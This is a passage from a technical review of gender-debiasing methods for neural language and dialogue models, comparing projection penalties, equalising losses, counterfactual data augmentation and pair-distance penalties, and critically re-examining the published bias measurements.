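At its best, the penalty lowered μ by 15% on the Penn Treebank, 13% on WikiText-2 and 33% on the news articles. In the news articles, a typical word was 1.7 times as frequent near one gender as near the other without the penalty, and 1.4 times with it. All three measures fell together. At λ = 1, μ was higher than without the penalty on all three collections, and on the Penn Treebank it slightly exceeded the value for the training text.

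Choosing the best λ by the same measure used to report the improvement makes the improvement look larger than it is. But neighbouring values of λ also lowered the measure. Of the 16 penalised models, 11 had a lower fixed-window μ than the unpenalised model for their collection, one had the same μ, and four had a higher one (three with λ = 1 and one with λ = 0.8). A moderate penalty therefore probably did reduce this measure, though only modestly on two of the three collections.

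The reversal at high λ might come from the overshooting described earlier, which could begin above λ = 1/30. That fits the results on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, where λ = 0.01 did best, but fits the news articles less well, since μ was still falling there between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

The measure may also understate the penalty's effect. Its fixed window weights gendered words before and after the target equally, but a penalty on separate input embeddings directly affects only what follows a neutral word. Counting the two sides separately would have shown whether the reduction came mainly from gendered words after the target.

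### Amplification and the perplexity trade-off

On all three collections, μ was lower in the text generated by Bordia and Bowman's unpenalised models than in the training text, with both the fixed and the decaying window. By this measure the models reduced bias, whereas Bordia and Bowman had been concerned that models amplify it. On the news articles, the fixed-window μ was 0.21 lower in the unpenalised model's text than in the training text, and the best penalty lowered it by only a further 0.17. Every β was also well below 1. Bordia and Bowman describe their findings on amplification as mixed. Qian and colleagues cite them as having shown that models amplify bias, but these averages do not support that claim.

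They also report a trade-off in which less bias means higher perplexity, but only the WikiText-2 results fit this description well. Perplexity on WikiText-2 stayed within about 0.2 points of the starting value up to λ = 0.1, then rose by 1.4 to 1.9 points. On the Penn Treebank it varied between 62.48 and 63.36, and two penalised models had slightly lower perplexity than the unpenalised one. On the news articles it fell from 118.01 to 116.19 at λ = 0.5, which also gave the lowest μ, and rose above 120 only at λ = 0.8 and 1.

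Some of these differences are too small to interpret. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retrained their best LSTMs from different random starting values. Perplexity varied by the equivalent of about 0.4 points on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2, and they treat a gap of 1.0 as a reliable difference between models. By that standard, none of the penalties detectably changed perplexity on the Penn Treebank, while those of 0.5 and above increased it on WikiText-2. Melis and colleagues did not test the news collection, so there is no comparable standard for judging the fall of 1.8 points there.

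Bordia and Bowman's poster extends the experiment to λ = 5, 10 and 100 on all three collections. The perplexity scales on the charts end at 75 for the Penn Treebank, 80 for WikiText-2 and 145 for the Daily Mail, so the models could apparently still predict text even at λ = 100, which is in the range the poster marks as unstable. The bias score on these charts can fall below zero, so it can't be μ, which is an average of absolute values. If it is an average of signed scores, strong skews in opposite directions could cancel out and put a text exactly on the line that Bordia and Bowman label as no bias.

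### The decaying window gives a different answer

According to Bordia and Bowman, the decaying window shows the same pattern as the fixed one. Their figures for μ show otherwise:

| Text | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| training text | 3.81 | 3.70 | 0.77 |
| λ = 0 | 2.23 | 3.48 | 0.43 |
| λ = 0.001 | 2.43 | 2.32 | |
| λ = 0.01 | 2.56 | 1.88 | |
| λ = 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.26 | 0.85 |
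| λ = 0.5 | 2.91 | 2.25 | 0.79 |
| λ = 0.8 | 3.43 | 2.07 | 0.96 |
| λ = 1 | 2.42 | 2.32 | 1.71 |

On the Penn Treebank and the news articles, every penalised model has a higher μ than the unpenalised one. At λ = 0.5, the setting that looked best for the news articles with the fixed window, μ nearly doubles. μ falls only on WikiText-2, the one collection for which Bordia and Bowman charted the penalty's effect in their talk. They describe the scores as lower than in the training text for small λ and rising afterwards. This is true of the Penn Treebank, but the penalty's effect should be measured against λ = 0. On the news articles, the penalised models also have a higher μ than the training text.

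The figures are also oddly large, since a wider window averages over more text and should bring scores closer to zero. A μ of 3.81 means that a typical word in the Penn Treebank is about 45 times as strongly associated with one gender as with the other. The likely reason is that distant words receive little weight. Suppose a rare word occurs once, with a male word five places away and the nearest female word 80 places away. The male word then has about 47 times the weight of the female word (1/0.95^75), which gives a score of −3.85 before any correction for totals. The fixed window would give this rare word no score. If many rare words are in this position, μ mostly reflects how far apart the gendered words are. That would also explain why μ is much lower for the news articles, where male and female words are more evenly balanced.

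Other comparisons cast doubt on the decaying window. On WikiText-2, the weakest penalty, λ = 0.001, hardly changed the fixed-window μ (0.70 to 0.69) but cut the decaying-window μ by a third. On the Penn Treebank at λ = 1, the same generated text has a β of 0.38 with the fixed window and −0.30 with the decaying one. Bordia and Bowman interpret a negative β as a reversal of the learned bias, but a real reversal should also have shown up within ten words of the target. The fixed-window results are therefore better evidence, but the decaying window can't reliably confirm them as a second measure was meant to.

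### How closely generated text follows the training text

The slope β mixes two quantities, the correlation r between a word's two scores and the relative spread of those scores:

β = r × σ(generated) / σ(training)

For the unpenalised Penn Treebank model, the correlation r between the training and generated scores is 0.40 × 1.00 / 0.91, or about 0.44, so the training scores account for only about 19% of the variation in the generated ones. The correlations for WikiText-2 and the news articles are about 0.35 and 0.30. These values are approximate because Bordia and Bowman dropped outliers when they fitted the slope and may not have done so when they calculated σ.

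By the same formula, β can fall because the correlation weakens or because the spread of scores narrows. On the news articles, the best penalty reduced β from 0.22 to 0.14. The correlation fell only from about 0.30 to 0.27, so most of the reduction came from a narrower spread. On WikiText-2, most of the reduction came from a weaker correlation, which fell from about 0.35 to 0.25, while the spread shrank by only 6%.

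Neither change proves that the model became fairer. A model that produced random words would have a β near zero, because its output would keep none of the training text's associations. Random error in the training scores also flattens the fitted line, so a β below 1 doesn't by itself show that a model weakens bias. But that error is the same for every λ, so β is more useful for comparing penalties than for measuring amplification.

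### Individual words and generated sentences

Bordia and Bowman also list fixed-window scores for selected words. These come from the news articles:

| Word | Training text | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crying | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| fragile | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.20 | |
| makeup | 1.60 | 1.63 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 1.09 | |
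| lawyer | −0.39 | −0.47 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| leadership | −0.25 | −0.74 | −0.28 | −0.68 | −0.57 | −0.99 |
| prisoners | −0.52 | −0.99 | −0.18 | −0.29 | −0.17 | −1.59 |

At λ = 0.1, all six scores are closer to zero than without the penalty. *Lawyer* goes from 1.6 times as frequent near male words to 1.15 times. But the words are not a random sample. Every word in the published lists has a more extreme score in the unpenalised model's text than in the training text, although the average word has a less extreme one. Words picked for unusually high scores in one text will tend to score lower in the next, even if the model hasn't changed. The lists therefore can't show how large the penalty's effect is.

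The printed samples of generated text have a similar weakness. Bordia and Bowman use *crying*, *fragile*, *leadership* and *prisoner* as examples, partly because these words "show prominent debiasing effect". In the unpenalised sample, *crying* appears in a passage about a woman and her wedding. At λ = 1, the sample begins "he discovered peaceful facebook remains when he was caught crying officers". The pronoun has changed, but over the whole text *crying* was more strongly female at λ = 1 (0.87) than without the penalty (0.70). *Leadership* and *prisoners* were likewise more male at λ = 1 than at λ = 0, and *fragile* has no score at λ = 1. The sample also makes little sense, as one might expect from a model with a perplexity of about 120.

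Some of the listed words should not have received a score, because Bordia and Bowman say that they excluded gendered words. *Wife* is a target in WikiText-2, with −0.92 in the training text and −1.29 without the penalty, and *businessman* is a target in the news articles. The printed lists put *wife* on the male side. If Bordia and Bowman also used those lists for counting, every word near *wife* counted as near a male word. Even with a correct list, *wife* could easily score as male, because it so often follows *his*.

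### Noise

Many of the scores rest on very few occurrences. Bordia and Bowman do not publish their counts, but the WikiText-2 scores make it possible to reconstruct some of them. Within one text, the correction for the more common gender multiplies every word's ratio of female to male occurrences by the same number. If that number is about 2.42 in the unpenalised model's text, many of the listed scores turn into simple ratios:

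| Score at λ = 0 | Words with this score | Female to male occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | cousin, readers, talent, wore, Zenobia | 1 to 1 |
| −0.91 | focused, George, Taylor | 1 to 6 |
| −1.06 | Boston, Edward, Henry, idea, university | 1 to 7 |
| −1.20 | ambassador, Arts, Stephen, youth | 1 to 8 |
| −2.06 | failed, Peter | 1 to 19 |

Other scores also fit, such as 2.27 for *Katherine* and *partners* (4 to 1). The true counts could be multiples of these, for example 2 and 14, but five words would be unlikely to share exactly the same ratio if the counts were large.

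Valentini and colleagues give an approximate standard error for such a score, which depends on the number of female and male occurrences:

SE ≈ √(1/n_f + 1/n_m)

With counts of 1 and 7, the standard error is 1.07, so the 95% interval around *Boston*'s score of −1.06 runs from about −3.2 to 1.0. The interval would still include zero with counts of 2 and 14. The approximation is rough for numbers this small, but such counts clearly can't establish that *Boston* or *idea* leans male.

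Noise also raises μ, because random errors in either direction increase the absolute value of a score that is really zero. A neutral word that occurs on average 11 times with female words and 11 times with male words would have an average absolute score of about 0.34, the same as the best μ on the news articles. A model that used fewer gendered words would have smaller counts and therefore a higher μ, even if its stereotypes stayed the same. Bordia and Bowman do not report how many gendered words each model produced. Qian and colleagues later counted only words that occur more than 20 times with gendered words, to exclude such random effects.

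Bordia and Bowman report no repeat runs or error margins, so we can't tell how much the bias measures vary by chance between runs with the same λ. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall in μ, since it occurs at neighbouring values of λ. But on the Penn Treebank, the difference between 0.63 at λ = 0.01 and 0.64 at λ = 0.1 is too small to show which setting is best.

Personal names are another problem that more data would not solve. Gnadt and colleagues found that names such as *Greta* led models to write about well-known people, which affected the scores of the surrounding words. The WikiText-2 lists include *Edward*, *George*, *Henry*, *Peter* and *Katherine*. Their scores mainly reflect whether the person named is a man or a woman, and a model that lost this association would be less accurate but no fairer.

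Bordia and Bowman think it highly likely that significant bias remains in the penalised models, "just not bias that we can detect on this measure". The score depends only on which words appear near each other, so it counts *leader* as near *she* in both *she was never a leader* and *she was a born leader*.

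## Qian and colleagues' comparison: penalising the embeddings or the predictions

Within weeks of the projection penalty's introduction, Qian and colleagues tested it with a wider set of measures. They presented the results at a student workshop in Florence in the summer of 2019, and they thank both Bordia and Bowman for advice or discussion. They compared the penalty with two other methods. The first, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), comes from *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). It adds a copy of the training text with the gendered words swapped and keeps the loss unchanged. The second was their own equalising loss, which penalises the model's predictions instead of its embeddings.

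All their models are LSTMs with two layers of 300 units, trained on a random 5% of the Daily Mail articles. The embeddings start from GloVe, a published set of 300-dimensional word vectors trained on other text. A list of 223 female-male word pairs defines the gendered words.

### The equalising loss

At every position in a text, the equalising loss compares the predicted probabilities of the two words in each pair, f (female) and m (male), and averages over all G pairs:

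L_E = (1/G) Σ_i | log( p(f_i) / p(m_i) ) |

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus λ times L_E, averaged over all positions.

Suppose the list had only two pairs. After *The doctor said that*, the model gives *he* a probability of 0.30, *she* 0.10, *man* 0.002 and *woman* 0.001. The absolute log ratios are 1.10 for the pronouns and 0.69 for the nouns, so the loss, which is their mean, is 0.90. If training moved *he* and *she* to 0.20 each, the loss would fall to 0.35. The cross-entropy loss would rise by 0.41 wherever the text continued with *he* and fall by 0.69 wherever it continued with *she*.

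*Man* and *woman* have a combined probability of only 0.3% in this example, yet they contribute more than a third of the original loss. The loss depends only on the ratio of probabilities within each pair, so an unlikely pair counts as much as a likely one. Qian and colleagues think this helps preserve meaning, because the loss pushes the probabilities of *congressman* and *congresswoman* together, and those of *actor* and *actress*, but doesn't penalise differences in probability between politicians and actors.

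### What the loss does to the output embeddings

Qian and colleagues do not analyse how a network would lower this loss, but the answer follows from the softmax formula, in which the odds of two words depend only on the gap between their scores. Many models also add a constant b to each word's score, which gives

log( p(f) / p(m) ) = (v_f − v_m) · h + (b_f − b_m)

where v_f and v_m are the output embeddings and h is the hidden state. If the constants are equal, the network can bring the log ratio to zero either by shrinking the gap between the two output embeddings or by turning the hidden state until it is perpendicular to that gap.

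If the gap v_she − v_he is (−0.5, 0.1) and the hidden state after *The doctor said that* is (2, 1), the log ratio of *she* to *he* is −0.9, so *he* is about 2.5 times as likely as *she*. Changing the hidden state to (0.2, 1) makes the pronouns equally likely without changing their vectors, so a different hidden state can still favour *she* after *My sister said that*. Shrinking the gap lowers the loss in every context at once, so it is the easier change to learn in training, but it also weakens the preference for *she* after *My sister said that*.

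Because the equalising loss uses an absolute value, its gradient with respect to v_f for a single pair is h/G or −h/G until the two probabilities are equal, however small the remaining difference. The gradient of Bordia and Bowman's squared penalty, by contrast, shrinks as the projection shrinks. The opposing gradient from the cross-entropy loss depends on how often the text uses the two words, so rare pairs should become equal at a small λ, and common ones such as *he* and *she* only at a larger one.

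### How the team measured bias

For each setting, the model wrote 10,000 documents of 500 words. Co-occurrence bias is the average over neutral words w of

| log( c(w,m) / c(w,f) ) |

where c(w,m) and c(w,f) count how often w occurs near male and female words. The normalised version first divides each count by the total number of male or female words in the text, to correct for a text that mentions one gender more often. Qian and colleagues report the male-to-female ratio as well, because they regard mentioning one gender more often as a bias in its own right.

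Template bias comes directly from the model's probabilities. One set of sentences starts with a gendered word (*She is a …*) and compares the probabilities of each occupation o after the two words of a pair:

bias given gender = average over o and i of | log( p(o|f_i) / p(o|m_i) ) |

The other set starts with the occupation (*The doctor is a …*) and compares the probabilities of the two gendered words:

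bias given occupation = average over o and i of | log( p(f_i|o) / p(m_i|o) ) |

Bias given occupation includes differences unrelated to stereotypes. If a model made *man* three times as likely as *woman* after every occupation, that pair would score 1.10, even though the model treated all occupations alike. The measure also gives little information about pronouns, because neither *he* nor *she* fits after *The doctor is a*.

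Embedding distance bias measures whether an occupation's vector is closer to the male or to the female word of a pair:

| ‖o − m‖ − ‖o − f‖ |

Two columns of the published results do not fit their formulas. The unpenalised model has a bias given gender of 97.8. If that were an average log ratio, occupations would be about 10⁴² times as likely after one word of a pair as after the other. The team may have left out a division by the 223 pairs, which would give 0.44, a believable ratio of 1.55. The formula for embedding distance bias is a sum over all occupations and pairs, but the published values look like averages. Models can still be compared within a column if the team made the same calculation for each of them.

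### The results

| Text or model | Co-occurrence bias | Normalised | Male-to-female ratio | Template bias given occupation | Template bias given gender | Embedding distance bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.340 | 0.213 | | | | | |
| No penalty | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.415 | 1.447 | 97.8 | 0.528 | 117.8 |
| Projection penalty | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.028 | 1.861 | 108.7 | 0.373 | 114.4 |
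| CDA | 0.208 | 0.149 | 1.037 | 0.703 | 56.8 | 0.268 | 118.0 |
| Equalising loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.245 | 1.445 | 0.111 | 9.3 | 0.077 | 118.6 |
| Equalising loss, λ = 1 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 1.049 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 121.0 |
| Equalising loss, λ = 0.5, with CDA | 0.205 | 0.145 | 1.012 | 0.000 | 0.2 | 0.000 | 118.0 |

The projection penalty cut co-occurrence bias by 28% and embedding distance bias by 29%, and it had the lowest perplexity of all the models. But it raised normalised co-occurrence bias by 17%, template bias given occupation by 29% and template bias given gender by 11%. CDA reduced every bias measure by between 42% and 61% and hardly changed perplexity, but it doubled the amount of training text. The equalising loss at λ = 1 did about as well as CDA on co-occurrence and brought the other three bias measures close to zero. Combining CDA with the equalising loss gave the lowest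 value on every bias measure.

### Why the projection penalty improved some measures and worsened others

The two versions of co-occurrence bias disagree mainly because of the male-to-female ratio. A word's plain score (before taking the absolute value) is its normalised score plus the logarithm of that ratio. This logarithm is 0.35 for the unpenalised model and 0.03 for the penalised one. So the penalised model improved on the plain measure by mentioning women almost as often as men, while the typical neutral word became more unevenly associated with one gender. The penalised model's two published averages differ by 0.05, more than the 0.03 that the formulas allow with a ratio of 1.028, but this discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.

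It is unclear why the ratio fell. The penalty acts on words such as *nurse* and *doctor*, and it has no term for how often the model writes *he* or *she*. Qian and colleagues report one result for each setting, so the fall may just be variation between training runs.

Template bias depends largely on parts of the network that the penalty does not constrain. With separate matrices, a penalty on input embeddings acts at most indirectly on which occupation follows *She is a …*. In a tied model it also acts on the output embedding of *doctor*, but the network can compensate for the smaller gender component by responding more strongly to the pronoun. In *The doctor is a …*, the penalty acts on the input word *doctor*, but much of this measure probably reflects the general gap between male and female words, which comes from the output embeddings of the gendered words and their constants. The average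 gap between the two words of a pair grew from a factor of 4.3 to 6.4.

The fall in embedding distance bias is surprisingly small for a penalty that acts on the embeddings. Qian and colleagues treat this measure as equivalent to the projection of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but the two agree only if paired words have vectors of equal length. In general,

‖o − m‖² − ‖o − f‖² = 2 o · (f − m) + ‖m‖² − ‖f‖²

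The projection penalty shrinks the term that contains o, the occupation's vector, but not the difference in length between the paired words. Suppose *doctor* is at (0, 1), a male word at (1, 0) and its female partner at (−0.5, 0). *Doctor* then has no component along the line between the pair, but it is 1.41 from the male word and 1.12 from the female word. The equalising loss does better on this measure because it can move the paired words themselves.

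### How far the retest agrees with the original

Bordia and Bowman also normalised their word score, so the normalised column is the closest match to their μ. Their best penalty lowered μ by a third on news articles, whereas the same kind of penalty raised the normalised score here. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

- Bordia and Bowman trained a larger network, with three layers and 400-number embeddings, on roughly a fifth as much news text.
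- Their embeddings started from random numbers. GloVe vectors carry gender associations from the start, so the penalty had to remove information and not just discourage the model from learning it.
- Their news list had 28 defining pairs against 223, and they used enough directions to cover half of the variation. Qian and colleagues write of a single gender "axis", so they may have penalised only one direction.
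- They scored rare words as well, which the retest left out.

The choice of λ may matter as much as any of these. Qian and colleagues tuned it and report their best result, but they don't give the value or the measure they used to choose it. In the original experiment on news articles, μ fell at λ = 0.5 but rose at λ = 1. The best λ for perplexity or plain co-occurrence could easily have been a poor choice for the normalised score.

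The two experiments also gave different results for models without a penalty. In the retest, the unpenalised model amplified bias, which rose from 0.340 in the training text to 0.531 in the generated text on the plain measure, and from 0.213 to 0.282 on the normalised one. In Bordia and Bowman's experiments, generated text had lower scores than training text. Random error from rare words inflated Bordia and Bowman's scores by an unknown amount, so the retest is better evidence on this point, though it covers only one model and one newspaper.

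In two separate implementations, the projection penalty can lower perplexity on news text. Qian and colleagues suggest that the penalty has a slight regularising effect, keeping the model from fitting its training text too closely. This explanation is more plausible with both results than with either alone. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison, so the evidence that the penalty fails on three of the five bias measures comes from a single experiment.

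### What the equalising loss erases

At λ = 0.01, the equalising loss cut template bias given occupation by 92%, while plain co-occurrence bias fell by only 7% and the male-to-female ratio did not fall. This is what one would expect if rare pairs become equal first. The template measure gives all 223 pairs the same weight, and most of them must be rare, whereas co-occurrence depends mainly on common words such as *he* and *her*. At λ = 1, the male-to-female ratio was also close to 1, so at that strength the loss was affecting the common words too.

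The near-zero embedding distances suggest how it did so. If every occupation is equally far from both words of every pair, the paired vectors have almost certainly merged. The loss acts directly only on output embeddings, so the team either measured those or tied the input and output embeddings, which was possible because the embeddings and the hidden layers both had 300 dimensions. Tying would also explain the fall in template bias given gender. The loss never compares the probabilities of occupations, but if *he* and *she* have nearly the same input vector, the network can hardly distinguish *He is a* from *She is a*.

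A model in that state has lost both its stereotypes and its ability to keep track of a person's gender. Qian and colleagues take the modest rise in perplexity as a sign that this does little damage, but perplexity is a weak test of it. The rise from 117.8 to 121.0 is an increase of 0.026 in cross-entropy per word. Suppose that one word in 25 is gendered, and that a model predicts the right gender with certainty. If it guessed the gender at random instead, cross-entropy would rise by 0.69 at each gendered word, or 0.028 per word of text, and perplexity would rise to about 121.2. The observed rise is therefore compatible with an almost complete loss of gender information.

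The combination with CDA is some evidence against this reading. Its paired vectors also seem to have merged, yet its perplexity is the same as that of CDA alone. However, the doubled training text might hide the damage, and Qian and colleagues do not say whether they tested these models on original or swapped text.

They also conclude from CDA that "dataset debiasing alone cannot be trusted", because a model trained on balanced text still showed template bias. But their set-up does not isolate the effect of the data. All the models started from GloVe vectors, whose gender associations come from text in which gendered words had not been swapped. A CDA model with random starting vectors would have been a fairer test.

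The co-occurrence scores can't distinguish between CDA, the equalising loss and their combination. An unbiased word that occurs 113 times near gendered words would have an average absolute score of about 0.15 from random variation. The three normalised scores are 0.149, 0.153 and 0.145, so chance could account for nearly all of the remaining measured bias.

### Words without partners and contexts that settle the gender

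The equalising loss applies only to listed word pairs, so it misses words without a partner, such as *pregnant*. Qian and colleagues note that CDA and the projection penalty also depend on word pairs. Some pairs also fit badly, such as those in Bordia and Bowman's lists that match *her* with both *his* and *him*. With such a list, the equalising loss could reach zero only if *his* and *him* were equally likely at every position, which English grammar rules out.

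A more serious problem is that the loss ignores context. Suppose the model gives *she* a probability of 0.39 and *he* 0.01 after *My sister said that*. The absolute log ratio is then 3.66, more than three times the 1.10 for the pronouns after *The doctor said that*. The penalty is largest where the model is rightly confident. The cross-entropy loss counteracts the penalty there, but none of the team's measures would show whether it fails to, because the templates contain only occupations that the team considers neutral. The team proposes a context-aware loss as future work.

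Image captioning already had a loss that equalised the probabilities of gendered words. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM to describe photographs with two added losses. Where the human caption contains *woman* or *man*, the "appearance confusion" loss masks the person in the picture and penalises the difference between the probabilities of the two words. The "confident" loss uses the unmasked picture and penalises the model for giving the wrong gender a high probability relative to the right one. Without either loss, the model confused men and women in 12.8% of its captions. The confusion loss alone reduced this to 9.6%, the confident loss alone to 7.6%, and both together to 7.0%, so equalising was the less effective of the two. The full model also named men correctly less often, in 59% of captions rather than 75%, mostly because it more often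 used a neutral word such as *person*.

This solution does not transfer easily to text. Burns and colleagues knew what to mask because they had outlines of the people in each photograph. In text, the clue to a person's gender may be the word *sister*, a first name or a pronoun three sentences earlier, and someone would have to mark it before a loss could treat *my sister* differently from *the doctor*.

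In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) estimate separately how much stereotypes and factual gender affect a model's choice between *he* and *she*, which the 2019 comparison did not do. They give the model openings such as *The salesperson laughed because* and *The king laughed because*. In the transformer Llama 3 8B, their earlier debiasing method, which edits the weights of a finished model, reduced the influence of stereotypes from 0.262 to 0.069 and that of factual gender almost as steeply, from 0.333 to 0.090. A newer version designed to protect factual gender preserved more of its influence (0.209), but also left stereotypes with more influence (0.140).

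## Liu and colleagues' dialogue model: pulling paired words together

Qian and colleagues' equalising loss apparently merged paired words' vectors as a side effect. Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, directly penalised the distance between the vectors of paired words. They worked on a chatbot, which replies to a message instead of continuing a text. They checked whether its replies changed when a message was about a woman rather than a man.

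The chatbot is an encoder-decoder made of two three-layer LSTMs with 1,024 units in the hidden state. The encoder reads the message word by word, and its last hidden state becomes the starting state of the decoder, which generates the reply. The word embeddings are GloVe vectors, and the training data are about 2.5 million pairs of a Twitter message and its reply.

### The penalty

The pair-distance penalty adds up the distances between the vectors of paired words:

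total loss = cross-entropy loss + k Σ ‖e_w − e_w'‖

The sum runs over about 125 pairs, such as *he* and *she* or *husband* and *wife*. k is the penalty's weight, like λ in the other penalties, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

In the two-dimensional example used earlier for the projection penalty, *he* is at (1.0, 0.3) and *she* is at (−0.6, 0.3), so they are 1.6 apart. *Man* and *woman* are 1.2 apart. With k = 0.5, these two pairs add 1.4 to the loss.

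Bordia and Bowman's projection penalty moves *nurse* but not *he* or *she*, whereas the pair-distance penalty pulls *he* and *she* together and leaves *nurse* where it is. Both can shrink the dot product of *nurse* with the difference between *she* and *he*. With *nurse* at (−0.5, 0.4), that dot product is 0.8. It falls to zero if *nurse* loses its gender component or if *he* and *she* merge. Merging them works wherever *nurse* is, so the pair-distance penalty needs neither a gender subspace nor a list of neutral words.

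The method needs a good list of gendered words, and Liu and colleagues' list has gaps. It pairs *his* with *her* but omits *him*, and it has no first names, so the network can still learn to respond differently to *John* and *Mary*. It also lists *god*, *manager*, *hunter* and *poet* as male words, paired with *goddess*, *manageress*, *huntress* and *poetess*.

### Why the pairs merge

The distance in the formula is not squared, and this matters a great deal. Suppose that the model predicts text best when *he* and *she* are 1 apart, and that a gap of d raises the cross-entropy loss by ½(d − 1)². With the unsquared penalty, training minimises

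½(d − 1)² + kd

which gives d = 1 − k as long as k is below 1, and d = 0 from there on. With a squared penalty, training minimises

½(d − 1)² + kd²

which gives d = 1/(1 + 2k). This is never zero, however large k becomes.

| k | Gap with the unsquared penalty | Gap with the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 |

Like the equalising loss, the unsquared penalty pulls paired words together with constant strength, so it closes the gap between them whenever the text pulls them apart with a strength below k. The squared penalty's pull weakens as the gap shrinks, so even a weak opposing pull from the text keeps the words some distance apart.

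*Network Lasso* (Hallac, Leskovec and Boyd, 2015) describes the same effect for any set of linked vectors. With an unsquared distance, there is often a finite weight above which all the vectors are equal, and raising the weight further changes nothing. Squaring the distance makes linked vectors "similar but not identical" (*DANR*, 2020). The *Network Lasso* result holds for convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. The loss of an LSTM isn't convex, so the result is only a guide here.

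Ordinary training also does not make paired vectors exactly identical. *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (2021) notes that gradient descent sets no parameter exactly to zero under penalties of this type, and that exact zeros require an additional update, the proximal step. Liu and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent. Because the pull does not weaken as the vectors get closer, they would step past each other and back, and remain a tiny distance apart.

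As with a large projection penalty in AWD-LSTM, gradient clipping may have slowed the rest of training. For 125 pairs and k = 0.5, the penalty's gradient has a length of about 8 until the pairs coincide exactly. Liu and colleagues clipped gradients at 0.1. If that limit applied to the length of the whole gradient, it would have shrunk the cross-entropy gradient by a factor of about 80.

Once *he* and *she* have the same input vector, the encoder receives the same numbers for a message about a man and for its female counterpart. Its last hidden state is then the same for both messages, and so are the decoder's probabilities for the first word of the reply. According to ParlAI's *Seq2Seq Agent*, the documentation of the software that Liu and colleagues used, the decoder takes the most probable word at each step by default. This rule involves no chance, so both messages get the same reply. Vectors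 that differ very slightly give the same result unless two candidate words are almost equally probable. If the decoder drew words at random instead, the two replies could differ, but only by chance.

### The parallel-message test

To measure bias, Liu and colleagues took messages from another Twitter collection that contained gendered words on their list, and swapped each of these words for its partner. This gave 300,000 pairs of messages with the same content but a different gender for the people mentioned, not for the user. In an example from the team's later work, a user wishes that "he" could set foot on a sports floor, and the chatbot answers "I'm sure he's going to be a great guest". When the message has "she" instead, the chatbot answers "I'm sure she's a little jealous".

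Liu and colleagues used a classifier to label each reply as offensive or not. They scored sentiment from −1 to 1 with a program called VADER, and counted only replies above 0.8 as positive and those below −0.8 as negative. They also counted career words, such as *engineer* and *office*, and family words, such as *wedding* and *parent*. Each cell in the table gives the result for male messages, then for female messages.

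| Measure | No penalty | CDA | Pair-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies (%) | 36.76 / 40.10 | 35.82 / 37.35 | 22.98 / 22.98 |
| Positive replies (%) | 2.62 / 2.53 | 1.89 / 1.70 | 1.82 / 1.82 |
| Negative replies (%) | 0.71 / 1.15 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| Career words per reply | 0.0034 / 0.0030 | 0.0001 / 0.0002 | 0.0001 / 0.0001 |
| Family words per reply | 0.0216 / 0.0351 | 0.0027 / 0.0029 | 0.0014 / 0.0014 |

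Without a penalty, female messages got offensive replies more often than male messages did, along with 61% more negative replies and 62% more family words. The gap in career words could be due to chance (p = 0.21). CDA more than halved the gap in offensive replies, from 3.3 to 1.5 percentage points, but widened the gap in positive replies. With the pair-distance penalty, male and female messages scored the same on all five measures (p = 1.0 for each).

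These ties are too exact for a model that merely treats men and women alike on average. If a chatbot wrote separate replies to the two sets of messages, and each reply had a 23% chance of being offensive, the totals would typically differ by a few hundred out of 300,000. A tie on every measure suggests that the two sets of replies were the same. Liu and colleagues warn that the penalised model tends to give similar responses to both genders, which may make its replies less diverse.

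The gaps in the unpenalised model are harder to interpret than they look, because swapping words from this list can produce strange messages. *Oh my god* would count as a male message, with *Oh my goddess* as its female version. *I saw her* becomes *I saw his*, while *him* is left unchanged. A chatbot may respond oddly to such messages for reasons that have little to do with stereotypes. The family words also include *mother*, *wife*, *husband* and about twenty other gendered words, so a reply that only repeats *wife* from the message adds to the count.

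### The follow-up on Twitter and Reddit

A year later, an overlapping team tested the penalty again, as a baseline for a new method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, used the same kind of encoder-decoder, lowered k to 0.25 and ran the test with 30,000 message pairs for each of two collections. One was the Twitter collection, and the other consisted of 500,000 exchanges about films from the forum Reddit. They report the percentage of offensive replies to male and to female messages:

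| Model | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 17.5 / 22.3 | 21.3 / 27.3 |
| CDA | 30.8 / 32.1 | 38.3 / 52.9 |
| Pair-distance penalty | 24.15 / 24.14 | 48.06 / 48.06 |
| Debiased-Chat (their new method) | 12.8 / 13.3 | 17.4 / 17.8 |

Liu and colleagues explain the ties by saying that the penalised model "generates almost identical responses" to both kinds of message. On Reddit the tie is exact on every measure. On Twitter the rates of offensive replies differ by 0.007 percentage points, or two replies out of 30,000, as one would expect from vectors that are almost merged.

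On Reddit the penalty closed a 6-point gap between the genders, but it made offensive replies to both kinds of message far more common. The share of offensive replies to female messages, which had been the higher of the two, rose from 27.3% to 48.1%. On Twitter the penalised model also gave more offensive replies than the unpenalised one, although in the 2019 experiment, on the same kind of data, the rate had fallen from around 38% to 23% with the penalty. So the penalty reliably removes the difference between the genders, but it does not control how often the replies are offensive.

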